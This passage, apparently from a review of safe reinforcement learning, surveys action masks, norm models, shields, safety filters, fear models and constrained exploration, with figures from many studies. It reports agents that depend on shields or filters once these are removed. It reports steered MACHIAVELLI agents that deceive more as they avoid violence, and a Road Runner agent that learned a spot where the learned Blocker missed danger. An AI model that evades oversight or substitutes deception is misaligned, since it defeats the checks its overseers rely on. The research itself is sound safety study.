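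### The same command in another situation

Some errors arise because Hendrycks and colleagues' norm model takes only the command as input. If taking keys is theft in three of ten rooms, any threshold produces either seven false flags or three missed thefts, because the command gets the same score in every room. Delphi, GALAD's norm model, also received the situation as input, so it could in principle tell these cases apart.

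The annotations used as ground truth also leave out some context. The annotators marked an action as bad if it had a bad aspect, even if something else might outweigh it. Breaking into a house therefore counts as bad regardless of what happened before. Ammanabrolu and colleagues checked these labels by having five crowd workers judge each of 210 annotated game states, shown with the 15 preceding turns.

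The workers considered 81% of the situations morally salient. 67% of the time, they agreed with the original label on whether the action was good or bad. Agreement fell to 50% when the comparison also included whom the action affected, and to 24% with severity included.

The workers also disagreed among themselves. Pairs of workers gave the same good-or-bad verdict in 83% of comparisons, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was only 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. From these two figures, chance agreement works out to about 76%, probably because most of the labels were the same. In contrast, two of Hendrycks and colleagues' annotators, who used a shared set of examples, agreed on the broad moral category of all 42 scenarios they labelled. A detailed rubric can make labels consistent, but other people may still disagree with them.

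An oracle that uses these annotations is therefore exact only by the annotators' standard. It blocks some actions that many people would allow, so disputed flags may account for part of the reduction in completion. The 67% figure doesn't apply to ordinary commands, though, because the workers saw only states that the annotators had already marked as morally significant.

### What wrong blocks cost during training

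Better measurements of false flags come from research on physical safety, where agents can finish their tasks. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Doan, Le and Ta, 2025) studies small grid worlds where an agent must cross a field of lava. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward, and the only reward is at the goal.

One of their agents used a safety estimate learned from related tasks. In every state, it treated an action as unsafe if the action's estimate was below the state's average, and replaced such actions 95% of the time. Unless all the estimates are equal, at least one action falls below the average, so the rule blocked actions even when there was no lava nearby. This agent stayed around its starting point and never earned a reward.

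Doan and colleagues then added a check on the state itself, so that the agent looked for unsafe actions only when its surroundings resembled places where it had got into trouble before. With this check, the agent visited the whole grid and reached the goal. It entered the lava more often than the overcautious agent but much less often than agents without any protection. The results come from three runs per task and varied widely in two of the three tasks, but the overcautious agent clearly failed completely.

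The same mistake could occur with norms if a designer always blocked the worst-scoring commands. In an empty room, the agent would then lose harmless commands, because some commands rank last even when none breaks a norm.

A shield can also block actions because it has too little data about them. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the shield estimates the risk of each action from the agent's experience. If the estimated risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. The cautious shield therefore can't distinguish an action known to be risky from one that the agent has barely tried.

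The researchers measured how much wrongly flagged actions hurt an agent by comparing the learned shield with one given the true risks. In their task, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in.

| Shield | Reward | Episodes ending in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| True risks | 19.9 | 4.5% |
| Learned, cautious | 8.3 | 3.9% |

The learned shield cut the reward by more than half and made the agent almost no safer. In a task about avoiding another aircraft, caution even backfired. The agent found an imperfect route early on, and because there was little data about anything else, the shield kept it on that route, although a safer one may have existed.

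One remedy was to let the agent ignore the shield on the 5% of steps when it explored at random. This uncovered better routes in two of the five tasks. It works because the shield can learn whether an action was dangerous from whether the agent crashed. In a text game, trying a flagged action shows what reward it earns but not whether it is acceptable, so a norm model would also need human judgements or other evidence of harm to correct its false flags.

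A flawed mask can still be better than none. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) includes a task in which an agent may switch off a building's air conditioning three times a day to avoid peaks in electricity use. The mask allows this only when a forecast predicts high consumption. Without a mask, the agents never learned to solve the task, even with perfect forecasts. With the strictest mask, they solved it every time with perfect forecasts, 61% of the time with moderate errors and 34% with the largest errors tested. The agent also uses the forecast to choose its actions, so wrongly blocked actions account for only part of the decline.

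In another task from the same paper, an agent orders stock for a warehouse, and the mask keeps its orders close to what a rule of thumb recommends. When running out of stock was cheap, the rule was a poor guide, and with unpredictable delivery times the masks raised costs by 9% or 16%, depending on the form of the mask. When running out was four times as expensive, the rule was closer to the best policy, and the same masks cut costs by 2% to 5%.

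How much an error matters also depends on which action it affects. Wrongly blocking an action that the agent would never choose has no effect, but wrongly blocking it from descending a staircase can end its progress. Zabounidis and colleagues trained agents in Craftax with exact masks, then replaced the masks with a classifier's predictions. When they trained the classifier in a standard way, the best network's return fell from 45.0 to 21.2. When they instead gave more weight to errors that would change the agent's behaviour most, it fell only from 48.8 to 43.2. These agents had finished training before the masks were replaced, so the experiment doesn't measure what they would have failed to learn under imperfect masks.

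### When one violation replaces another

A norm model can flag one kind of violation correctly and still lead the agent into another. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, the researchers trained agents to maximise their scores in ten of the MACHIAVELLI games, then steered them by mixing each agent's choice probabilities with those from a classifier for a single kind of violation. Killing and physical harm tended to move in the opposite direction from deception and spying, so agents steered away from violence generally deceived and spied more. The researchers suggest that the games often offer a milder violation as the alternative to a severe one.

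Steering still reduced total violations, so the substitution was only partial. On a scale where an agent choosing at random scores 100, unsteered agents scored 162, while agents steered entirely by a single classifier averaged 95. Some substitution may also be an improvement, since lying to a guard is usually better than killing him.

The experiment doesn't show what would happen during learning, because the agents' Q-values no longer changed. Suppose an agent at a guarded door values killing the guard at 5, lying to him at 4 and asking permission at 2. At a temperature of 1, it lies 26% of the time. If a mask forbids only killing, it lies 88% of the time. An agent that has stopped learning would stay at that rate. But if lying gets a learning agent through the door, the rewards behind it would raise the value of lying further.

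Learning could also reduce the deception. The mask raises the probability of asking permission from 4% to 12%, so the agent has more chances to learn whether asking works. If the guard lets honest visitors in and liars get caught later, the agent may learn to prefer asking. Whether this happens depends on how the game rewards each option, which correlations between fully trained agents can't show.

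## What the agent does not learn about forbidden and dangerous states

An agent trained under a mask still has a value estimate for every action the mask blocked. In a table, that estimate stays at its initial value. In a neural network, it changes throughout training because the actions share parameters, even though the agent never tries the blocked action.

In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) studied agents that learn from a fixed record of past steps and can't collect more. They call the mistakes these agents make in valuing actions missing from the record *extrapolation error*. They proved that when the agent stores its values in a table, Q-learning on such a record finds the best values for an altered environment, where any missing action ends the episode immediately and gives a reward equal to that action's initial value.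 A mask leaves the same gaps in an agent's data, because the actions it blocks never enter the record.

### How a wrong guess spreads

If the maximum in the Q-learning update includes untried actions, it tends to select those the agent overestimates. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 0, and the network's estimate for each is wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The errors average out to zero, but the highest of the ten estimates is +1 unless all ten are too low (probability about 0.001). With γ = 0.9, the action leading to that state is then overestimated by 0.9, and the one before it by 0.81.

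In a network, the error can also grow with each update. Suppose the network represents the garden and the chest so similarly that it always rates forcing the chest 1.2 times as high as taking the key. The agent often takes the key but never forces the chest. With a learning rate of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, each update multiplies the key's value by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. A value that starts at 1 reaches 47 after 50 updates, although the agent has never received a reward.

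Fujimoto and his co-authors saw such growth in a simulated hopping task. In one test, two agents learned from identical data, but only one had chosen the actions. The other performed much worse in every trial, and its value estimates became unstable. In another test, an agent was trained on a million steps taken by an expert. It overestimated the value of actions the expert hadn't taken, so it soon began to choose them, and it failed to learn the task.

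An agent that collects its own data usually corrects such errors, because it tries the actions it overestimates and observes the results. *For SALE* (2023) explains that researchers therefore don't usually consider extrapolation error a problem for these agents. A mask prevents this correction for the actions it blocks. Restricting the maximum to permitted actions, as Krasowski and colleagues do, stops the errors from spreading to other values but doesn't correct them. The errors then have no effect on the agent's behaviour until someone removes the mask.

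Some agents also learn a *world model*, which predicts the next state after an action, and use it to plan ahead, but this doesn't avoid the problem. A masked agent's experience includes the stranger's gate but not the garden behind it, so a model trained on that experience has to extrapolate from other places to predict what happens in the garden. A planner that searches for the best predicted outcome is also likely to choose plans whose outcomes the model overestimates, for the same reason that taking the maximum over estimated action values favors overestimated actions.

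### Taking the mask away

The simplest way to test what an agent learned under a constraint is to train it with the constraint, then evaluate it without the constraint. Zabounidis and colleagues did this with the masks that removed invalid actions in Craftax and the MiniHack corridor.

| Network | Craftax, with mask | Craftax, without | Corridor, with mask | Corridor, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
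| Feedforward | 30.4 | −0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Recurrent | 38.3 | −0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Hybrid | 45.6 | −0.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Craftax deducts 0.1 for each point of health an agent loses, so an agent that loses nine points of health and achieves nothing gets a return of −0.9.

Zabounidis and colleagues attribute the collapse to the training signal that the mask removed. A masked agent learns from descending only in states where descending is valid, so it learns that descending is useful on a ladder but not that it is useless elsewhere. The network's internal features for valid and invalid states stayed highly correlated (about 0.75 to 0.85), so the high score for descending carried over to ordinary ground. Early in training, the network would have chosen to descend there with a probability of 0.3 to 0.5 if the mask hadn't prevented it. This is the reverse of the suppression that affects agents without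 a mask.

A norm mask could also keep an agent from learning the value of the actions it blocks. Suppose an agent may take things in its own kitchen but not in a stranger's garden. It learns in the kitchen that taking things is worthwhile, and the mask keeps it from learning whether that is also true in the garden. If the mask were later removed, the agent might steal a key from the garden even if the key were worthless.

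However, the Craftax figures may overstate the damage. The mask also stopped the agent from walking into lava, so removing it exposed the agent to a danger it had never had to avoid. The experiment also compared exact masks with masks from a learned predictor, but the agents in the table had no trained predictor. Zabounidis and colleagues describe the test as removing the masks, but if an untrained predictor supplied arbitrary masks instead, some of the collapse came from blocking the wrong actions.

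Huang and Ontañón ran a similar test in their strategy game and got a much milder result. Each game lasted up to 200 steps.

| Map | Return with mask | Return without mask | Steps spent selecting squares with no unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10×10 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24×24 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 |

Huang and Ontañón conclude that agents trained with a mask can still behave usefully without it. On the three larger maps, these agents scored far higher than agents trained with penalties.

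The scoring probably explains much of the difference. In the strategy game, a wasted command loses only time. On the largest map, the agents wasted about three-quarters of their steps and still earned 17 points with the rest. In the corridor, the only reward is 1 point for reaching the staircase, and by default an invalid action that takes no game time subtracts 0.01. An agent that reached the staircase every time but made 70 such actions on the way would score only 0.3. The corridor agents may therefore have reached the staircase inefficiently rather than failed to find it. In Craftax, delay is dangerous because the agent has to eat and drink and monsters can attack it.

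Another difference is that Huang and Ontañón's mask was partial, so their agents could still try some impossible orders and learn from the failure, whereas the Craftax mask covered every action. The Craftax agents also trained for 2,000 times as many steps, which gave the scores of masked actions much longer to drift. Neither group varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

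### Removing a safety filter

Most of the actions those masks blocked were useless rather than dangerous. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) studied whether agents come to depend on a filter that prevents dangerous actions. They trained 880 agents on three control tasks and tested each agent with the filter on and off.

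In two of the tasks, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from another and must come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 metres per second. Arriving faster counts as a crash. The filter enforces a speed limit that tightens as the craft approaches, and replaces any thrust that would break that limit. Some agents also received a small penalty whenever the filter intervened. The table gives success rates for one learning algorithm and one type of filter, averaged over ten training runs.

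| Task | Training | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions | Filter | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Filter and penalty | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Filter | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Filter and penalty | 89% | 92% |

In two dimensions, many agents had evidently learned to rely on the filter to brake. In three dimensions, the agents trained with the penalty did just as well without the filter as with it. On the third task, balancing a pendulum, agents succeeded every time with or without the filter. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on the filter, and found that this varied between training runs that differed only in their random seed. The penalty made dependence less likely.

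Some filters wait until the last moment and then hand control to a backup, while others make small corrections early to steer the agent away from the boundary. Agents generally learned from fewer samples with the late filters. Hamilton and colleagues think this is because an agent that can approach the boundary by itself sees more varied situations. Agents that trained without a filter but were penalized for each violation were consistently among the best when tested without one, though they had to commit violations in simulation to learn this.

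### Playing Snake without the shield

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each player steers a snake through corridors and wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off the other snake. At each crossing, the shield calculates how likely each corridor is to lead to a collision within the next 15 steps and blocks those that are too risky. If all of them are, it allows the safest.

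The researchers wanted an agent that would take risks, so they gave it 100 points for winning, including by cutting off its opponent, and only 10 for each apple. They deducted 100 for losing. They trained four agents for 270,000 steps each. One had no shield, and another had a shield that blocked actions with a risk above 1%. The other two had "informed" shields, which also penalized the agent 100 points for each blocked action. One informed shield blocked risks above 1%, and the other blocked risks above 50%. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the 1% shield.

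| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, 1% | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, 50% | 741 | 925 |

All three shielded agents earned more reward than the unshielded one during training, but did worse when they played without a shield afterwards. When all four played with a shield, they performed almost equally well, and none lost a game through a collision. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that an agent trained with a shield still needs it after training.

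Könighofer and colleagues attribute the ordinary shield's result to missing feedback. The agent never receives a negative reward for a blocked action, so the action may look like a safe alternative. This doesn't explain why the informed shields did so little to close the gap. They suggest that those shields penalise actions that could lead to a collision later, rather than those that immediately cause one, which may make it harder for the agent to learn what to avoid.

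The size of the penalty may have added to the confusion. If a corridor carries a 2% risk of a collision with a 100-point penalty, the expected loss is 2 points, but the strict informed shield deducts 100. The agent could learn to avoid the corridor without learning how dangerous it is. The shield also calculates risk on the assumption that the snake will make the safest choices later. A corridor that is safe under that assumption may be dangerous for an agent playing without a shield.

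The experiment covers one game, and the paper doesn't report how much wins vary between training runs. Over 1,000 games, chance can easily shift a total by 10 or 20 wins, so the totals with a shield are effectively tied. The gap between 870 and 776 wins is too large to be explained by luck in the test games, but a second training run could produce a different gap. A more cautious agent on another map gave similar results, except that it had considerably fewer collisions with the strict informed shield than with the other shields.

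In Snake, the agent loses 100 points when it collides, so the unshielded agent learned to avoid collisions from the points it lost. The text game Zork I has no penalty for stealing a lantern, and the theft helps the player, so an agent trained there without any constraint would learn what theft leads to but wouldn't learn to avoid it.

### Forgetting why a place is dangerous

Even an agent that has learned about danger from experience can lose that knowledge. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues demonstrated this in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) with a simple game called Adventure Seeker. The player stands on a hill and earns more per step the higher it is, but if it goes over the top, it falls and the episode ends. The best strategy is to stay high on the slope and step back near the edge. A standard Q-learning agent with a neural network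 learns this quickly. But as training continues, it starts moving uphill from every position and falls.

This happens because such agents usually train on random samples from a buffer of recent steps. Suppose the buffer holds 10,000 steps, of which 100 led to a fall. Once the agent has learned to stay back from the edge, the next 10,000 steps replace every record of a fall. In the remaining data, higher is always better, and the network can extend that trend beyond the edge. A huge penalty for falling doesn't help, because it is deleted from the buffer along with the fall.

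A bigger buffer only delays the problem. If the agent keeps everything, then after a million safe steps the 100 dangerous ones make up about 0.01% of its data, and about one in 300 training samples of 32 steps contains a dangerous step. An agent with a table doesn't forget in this way, since updating one entry leaves the others unchanged. In an agent with a network, a reward penalty for norm violations would have the same weakness as the penalty for falling, because the better the penalty works, the rarer violations become in the data.

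Lipton and colleagues' remedy is a second network, the *fear model*, which predicts how likely a state is to lead to catastrophe within a few steps. It has its own permanent store of dangerous states. Whenever a catastrophe occurs, the agent adds the last few states before it to this store. Half of each training sample for the fear model comes from the dangerous states and half from safe ones, however rare catastrophes have become. The agent then subtracts the prediction F, multiplied by a weight λ, from the target of its Q-learning update:

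r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 episodes. In the simple games, replaying catastrophes more often to an agent without a fear model didn't help. The fear model also has to detect danger early enough. In a pole-balancing task, some agents failed because their fear model detected danger only five moves ahead, when the pole was already bound to fall.

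In the Atari game Asteroids, agents with the fear model earned more reward and died less often than agents without it. In Seaquest, another Atari game, they earned more reward but died about as often, perhaps because dying was sometimes worth it.

Lipton and colleagues also proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends a share ε of its time in the danger zone, a perfectly accurate fear model lowers the average reward by at most λε. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.02, that is 0.01 per step. The guarantee is useful only if the best policy rarely enters the danger zone, which is a reasonable assumption for cliffs and collisions. It is of little use in the treasure game, where the best policy for the reward goes through the forbidden garden.

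### What agents learned while a person blocked them

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent catastrophes from the start of training. For about four hours, a person watched the agent, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for the rest of training.

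The experiments used three Atari games, each with its own definition of a catastrophe. In Pong, it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen; in Space Invaders, shooting one's own barriers; and in Road Runner, dying on the first level. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in every game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

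Even after mastering the game, the Pong agent had not reliably learned to avoid the forbidden zone. It still tried to enter about once in 80 episodes, and the Blocker had to stop it. To find out why, the researchers varied whether the agent kept learning and whether it chose its actions at random or always took the most probable one.

| Choice of action | Attempts per episode, still learning | Attempts per episode, learning stopped |
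|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Most probable | 0.079 | 0 |

Saunders and colleagues conclude that the agent kept attempting catastrophic actions because it kept forgetting to avoid them. Random choices weren't the main cause, since attempts became more frequent when the agent stopped choosing at random but went on learning, and less frequent only when it stopped learning. While it was learning, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. Other agents, which received penalties but had no Blocker after the initial period of human blocking, never stopped causing catastrophes.

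In Road Runner, dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the first level, which earns more points than struggling with the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented this until, after 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker failed to detect the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels and retrained it, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

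Good behaviour also makes the Blocker harder to train. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophes. That comes to 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about four and a half hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe. Collecting 120 examples from such an agent would take about 110 days of continuous watching.

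People now commonly intervene when training physical robots, and their interventions also serve as data. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one method that treats the start of each human takeover as a negative reward, and another that stores the person's corrections both as demonstrations and as ordinary experience. Such methods let the robot learn more from a dangerous moment than the fact that someone stopped it.

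### Learning about danger without going there

*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) points out that standard methods estimate the values of states by visiting them directly. An agent therefore needs another source of information about states it must not visit. Researchers have tried several sources, and each requires someone to already know part of what the agent is meant to learn.

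A masked agent can learn about forbidden actions from a set of rules. Zabounidis and colleagues gave their masked agents a side task they call *feasibility classification*, in which the network predicts which actions are valid in every state the agent visits. The function that supplies the mask also supplies the correct answers, so the agent gets a label for every action, including those it can't take. The network has to distinguish ladders from ordinary ground to predict the labels, and the correlation between its features for the two fell from about 0.8 to 0.4. After training, the agent can use its own predictions as the mask.

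In Craftax, the hybrid network reached a return of 43.2 with masks predicted by the classifier that this side task trained. The same network scored −0.9 without the side task and 43.9 if it had never had a mask. The recurrent network reached 36.4 with predicted masks, compared with 36.7 if it had never had a mask. Predicted masks therefore repaired nearly all the damage from removing the exact mask, but the agent still acted under a mask, which it now predicted itself. Training with exact masks didn't produce a better predictor, since agents that learned the side task without a mask performed about as well when both groups used predicted masks.

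Feasibility classification requires correct labels for every action in every visited state. In Craftax, these labels came from hand-written rules that mirror the game's code. For norms, the norm model could provide them, but the agent would then also learn that model's mistakes. The agent would learn that the model flags forcing the chest open, but not what is inside or who gets hurt.

A simulator can supply those consequences. The agent makes its mistakes in simulation, where they harm nobody, and then applies what it learned in the real world. Hamilton and colleagues suggest a more limited version as future work. Some safety filters already predict where an unsafe action would lead in order to decide whether to block it, and the agent could add that prediction to its training data as if it had taken the action. Both versions require a model that is accurate in dangerous states. That is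 feasible for a pendulum, whose equations are known. Saunders and colleagues consider it infeasible for many tasks that involve people, because a simulator would have to predict how a person changes their behaviour in response to the agent. Most social norms concern situations of this kind.

Lipton and colleagues train their fear model on recorded failures. The model needs no rules or simulator, only someone or something that can recognise a catastrophe after it has happened. But catastrophes have to happen enough times for the model to generalise. The failures could come from other agents or from people, so the learner would not have to fail itself. The record would still not cover actions that nobody in it took, and extrapolation error would again be a problem for those actions.

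Saunders and colleagues suggest that an agent could also build a good world model in safe places and use it to infer what would be dangerous elsewhere. They compare this to chemists, who avoid certain substances that no human has been exposed to. Chemists can infer this reliably because they know chemistry, and an agent would need comparably general knowledge about its world.

A person may be able to judge a simulated situation that the agent has not actually encountered. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea in a method called ReQueST. A world model generates imaginary sequences of states and actions, and a user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Several networks learn to predict the labels, and the agent plans using the average of their predictions.

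ReQueST doesn't pick the imaginary sequences at random. It searches for four kinds:

- sequences on which the networks disagree most, since a label there is likely to change their predictions
- sequences they predict to be very good, which may expose rewards they predict by mistake
- sequences they predict to be very bad, which provide examples of danger
- sequences unlike any that the user has already labelled

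The second kind directly addresses the overestimates that the maximum in Q-learning would otherwise select. If the networks wrongly predict a high reward for forcing the chest, the search produces a sequence in which the agent forces it, and the user can correct the prediction before the agent acts on it.

The search also rewards sequences that are realistic according to the world model. Without this reward, it may produce sequences that no person could interpret or that would never occur. If the reward is too strong, the sequences stay so close to ordinary experience that the user never sees anything dangerous.

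In a two-dimensional navigation task, ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the resulting agent never entered one. The methods it was compared with didn't learn to recognise any, and their agents failed 75% of the time. Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users, who don't get tired or misread strange images. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) studies learning from human feedback in three-dimensional environments, where a model has much more to get right.

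To train the world model behind the navigation result, Reddy and colleagues first let random policies explore a wide variety of states with no user watching. In a real environment, that exploration could cause the harm that the imagined sequences are supposed to prevent. They suggest using an expert's safe demonstrations instead, but a world model trained on those would have little or no data about dangerous states. In the treasure game, the model would have to make up the garden, so the user might be judging a scene that looks nothing like the real one.

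## Adjustable penalties and permitted sets that grow

A designer who fixes a penalty in advance has to guess how much a violation should cost. Constrained optimisation replaces that guess with a limit on violations and leaves the training process to find the penalty:

maximise the expected return, subject to expected violations ≤ β

Here β is the *budget*, the average number of violations per episode that the designer will accept. A standard way to solve the problem is to charge the agent λ for each violation and to adjust λ during training:

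λ ← max(0, λ + α (C − β))

The penalty λ, known as a *Lagrange multiplier*, rises while the agent's current average number of violations, C, exceeds the budget and falls while C is below it. The parameter α controls how fast λ changes.

Suppose β = 0.5, α = 0.1 and λ = 2 in the treasure game, with one update per episode. A robbery involves three violations, so it raises λ by 0.1 × (3 − 0.5) = 0.25, to 2.25. An episode without violations lowers λ by 0.05. Robbery stops being worthwhile when λ is just under 3, so λ rises to about that value and stays near it. If the agent responds at once to each change, it robs the stranger in about one episode in six, because one rise of 0.25 cancels five falls of 0.05. Three violations every six episodes average exactly 0.5 per episode, which matches the budget β. Because the budget limits only the average, the agent can stay within it and still occasionally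 commit a complete robbery.

The same rule also lowers a penalty that starts too high. If λ starts at 10, it drops below 3 after about 140 episodes without violations, whereas a penalty fixed at 10 would in practice keep a softmax agent from ever finding the treasure.

### Counting later violations in text games

Li, Devidze and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Jiminy Cricket in *Ethics in Action*. They object that policy shaping ignores later violations, as in the ticket example, and emphasise the reverse case, in which one small violation avoids several others. Suppose an agent can reach a sick friend either by climbing a neighbour's fence, which is one violation, or by taking a road on which it will have to steal three times. Policy shaping with a large penalty steers the agent onto the road, because setting out on the road isn't flagged. An agent that adds up expected violations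 climbs the fence.

Their agent has an actor, which chooses commands, and a critic, which estimates Q-values from the game's points. A third network estimates future violations. Its target for each command is the command's own cost plus the discounted estimate for the next one, much as in Q-learning. The actor weighs the two estimates using λ. The costs come from the games' annotations, so the agent has an oracle. Every immoral action has a cost of 1, whether it is murder or trespass, and all other actions have a cost of 0.

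The agents trained for up to 15,000 steps, with three runs per setting. In Zork I, Witness and Suspect, the agent committed substantially fewer violations with the constraint than without it. Its score stayed the same in Suspect, but the unconstrained agent could score higher in the other two games.

Li and colleagues then compared starting values of 5 and 10 for λ with fixed penalties of 5 and 10 in Zork I, Seastalker and Witness. Violation scores differed more between the two fixed penalties than between the two starting values. They concluded that an adjustable penalty depends less on the designer's first guess.

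Adjusting the penalty may not explain the result. The multiplier's learning rate was 0.0001, so with one update per step, a steady excess of 1 over the budget would raise λ by only 1.5 during the whole run. Unless the estimates were far from the budget, λ stayed near its starting value. The agent with fixed penalties also used a different learning algorithm and ignored later violations, and either difference could be the cause. A fixed reward penalty would have been a useful comparison, since Q-learning already passes it back to earlier choices. The evidence is also limited, with three games in each comparison and results shown only as curves.

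In a further experiment, Li and colleagues let the training process adjust the multiplier's learning rate too. This reduced violations from both starting values in Witness, but only from the starting value of 10 in Moonmist. The adjustment has its own settings, and the best ones varied between games.

### Making coverage the goal

A multiplier reacts to violations that have already happened, so the agent's behaviour can swing back and forth across the limit. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, measured this with an agent whose only task is to explore. The agent maximises the entropy of its visitation distribution over state-action pairs while keeping a cost below a limit. With 100 pairs, an agent that visits all of them equally has an entropy of 4.6. If it spends half its time on one pair and divides the rest evenly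 among the other 99, the entropy is about 3.0.

Instead of a multiplier, they use a penalty that grows with the square of the excess:

penalty = w × (amount over the limit)²

With w = 100, an excess of 0.1 costs 1 and an excess of 0.01 costs 0.01. An agent within the limit pays nothing.

Over ten runs in a small grid world, 92% of the policies from the last 1,000 rounds of training with the squared penalty were below the limit or within 0.01 of it, compared with 51% for a tuned multiplier method. On a task where the agent swings up a pole on a cart without letting the cart stray too far, the figures were 94% and 53%. Once w was large enough to enforce the limit, its value mattered little for final coverage. Larger values mainly slowed training, which took about 2,200 rounds at w = 0.005 and 10,000 at w = 100.

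Wolf and colleagues also prove that, in finite environments and under some technical conditions, the final policy comes close to the best coverage the limit allows. The number of trial runs in their bound grows with the sixth power of the desired precision, so halving the tolerated error multiplies that number by about 64. The guarantee doesn't limit violations during training.

This objective addresses the narrow experience of constrained agents by favouring the policy that explores most widely within the budget. But with a budget of zero, the agent at the stranger's gate would still walk away every time.

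### Enlarging a region known to be safe

A budget tolerates some violations while the agent learns. For a rover on Mars, even one fall may be too many, so a stricter approach lets the agent visit only states it can already show are safe. The agent then uses its measurements from those states to extend the permitted region.

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, describe a recent version called CoLSAFE-MDP. It works as follows:

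1. The agent starts from a few states that someone has established are safe.
2. Wherever it goes, it takes noisy measurements of safety and reward. It averages nearby measurements to estimate each state's safety, with a lower and an upper bound.
3. It adds a state to the permitted set if the worst case consistent with the bounds is still safe. The state must also be reachable from the permitted set, with a safe way back.
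4. It finds the edge of the set, meaning permitted states from which one action leads to a state that may be safe but hasn't qualified yet. It travels to the most uncertain of these without leaving the set, and measures again.
5. When the uncertainty within the set is small enough, it stops expanding and looks for reward inside.

The third step depends on safety changing gradually. The safety value may differ by at most L between two states one unit apart, and the agent has to know L. Suppose a state is safe if its value is at least 0, L is 0.5 per square, and the rover measures 0.8 at its current square with a margin of error of 0.2. The true value there is at least 0.6. One square away it is at least 0.1, so the rover may go there. Two squares away it could be as low as −0.4, so the rover has to measure from the nearer square first.

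If the assumptions hold, the probability that the agent never enters an unsafe state is at least a chosen level, which was 95% in the experiments. The expansion ends after a finite number of steps, and the final policy is close to the best one within the safe region. The agent also has to know in advance where each action leads, though not whether the destination is safe.

Murali and colleagues tested the method on terrain data from Mars, counting slopes steeper than 29° as unsafe. It committed no violations and its policy earned an average reward of 0.98, compared with one violation and 0.57 for an earlier method. They also report that it certified 1,979 safe states, against 674 for the earlier method. The 1,979 figure can't be right for the terrain as described, because a 40-by-40 grid has only 1,600 squares, and a sixth of them were unsafe. The earlier method ran with a rule that stops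 the expansion early, which may account for part of its lower reward.

### Handing over to a trusted policy

Mapping a safe region state by state is impractical when there are too many states to list. An alternative is to give the agent a cautious policy it can switch to before it reaches an unsafe state.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) call their version SOOPER in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. The trusted policy may come from a simulator or recorded data, and it has to be safe but not good at the task. Before each action, the agent makes a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if it takes the action and the trusted policy then takes over. It adds this estimate to the cost already incurred in the episode. If the total is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the trusted policy acts.

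Ignoring discounting, suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has used 6. If the estimate for the next action is 3, the total is 9 and the agent proceeds. If the estimate is 4.5, the total is 10.5 and the trusted policy takes over. The estimate includes a margin for uncertainty, so unfamiliar actions get high estimates at first. As the agent collects data, the margin shrinks and the agent can go further before the trusted policy takes over.

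The agent practises in a learned model of its environment, where an episode ends whenever the trusted policy would take over. The agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward that policy would still earn, so it learns to avoid a handover only when it can do better by itself within the budget. This solves a problem with ordinary replacement shields, where an agent may record the substitute action's result as the result of its own proposal.

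Wendl and colleagues prove that the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode, with high probability, and that the agent's performance approaches the optimum. The proof assumes that the environment changes smoothly, with known limits on how fast, that the trusted policy is safe, and that the estimates of uncertainty are accurate. In the experiments, those estimates came from the disagreement among several neural networks, and the theory doesn't guarantee that estimates made this way are accurate.

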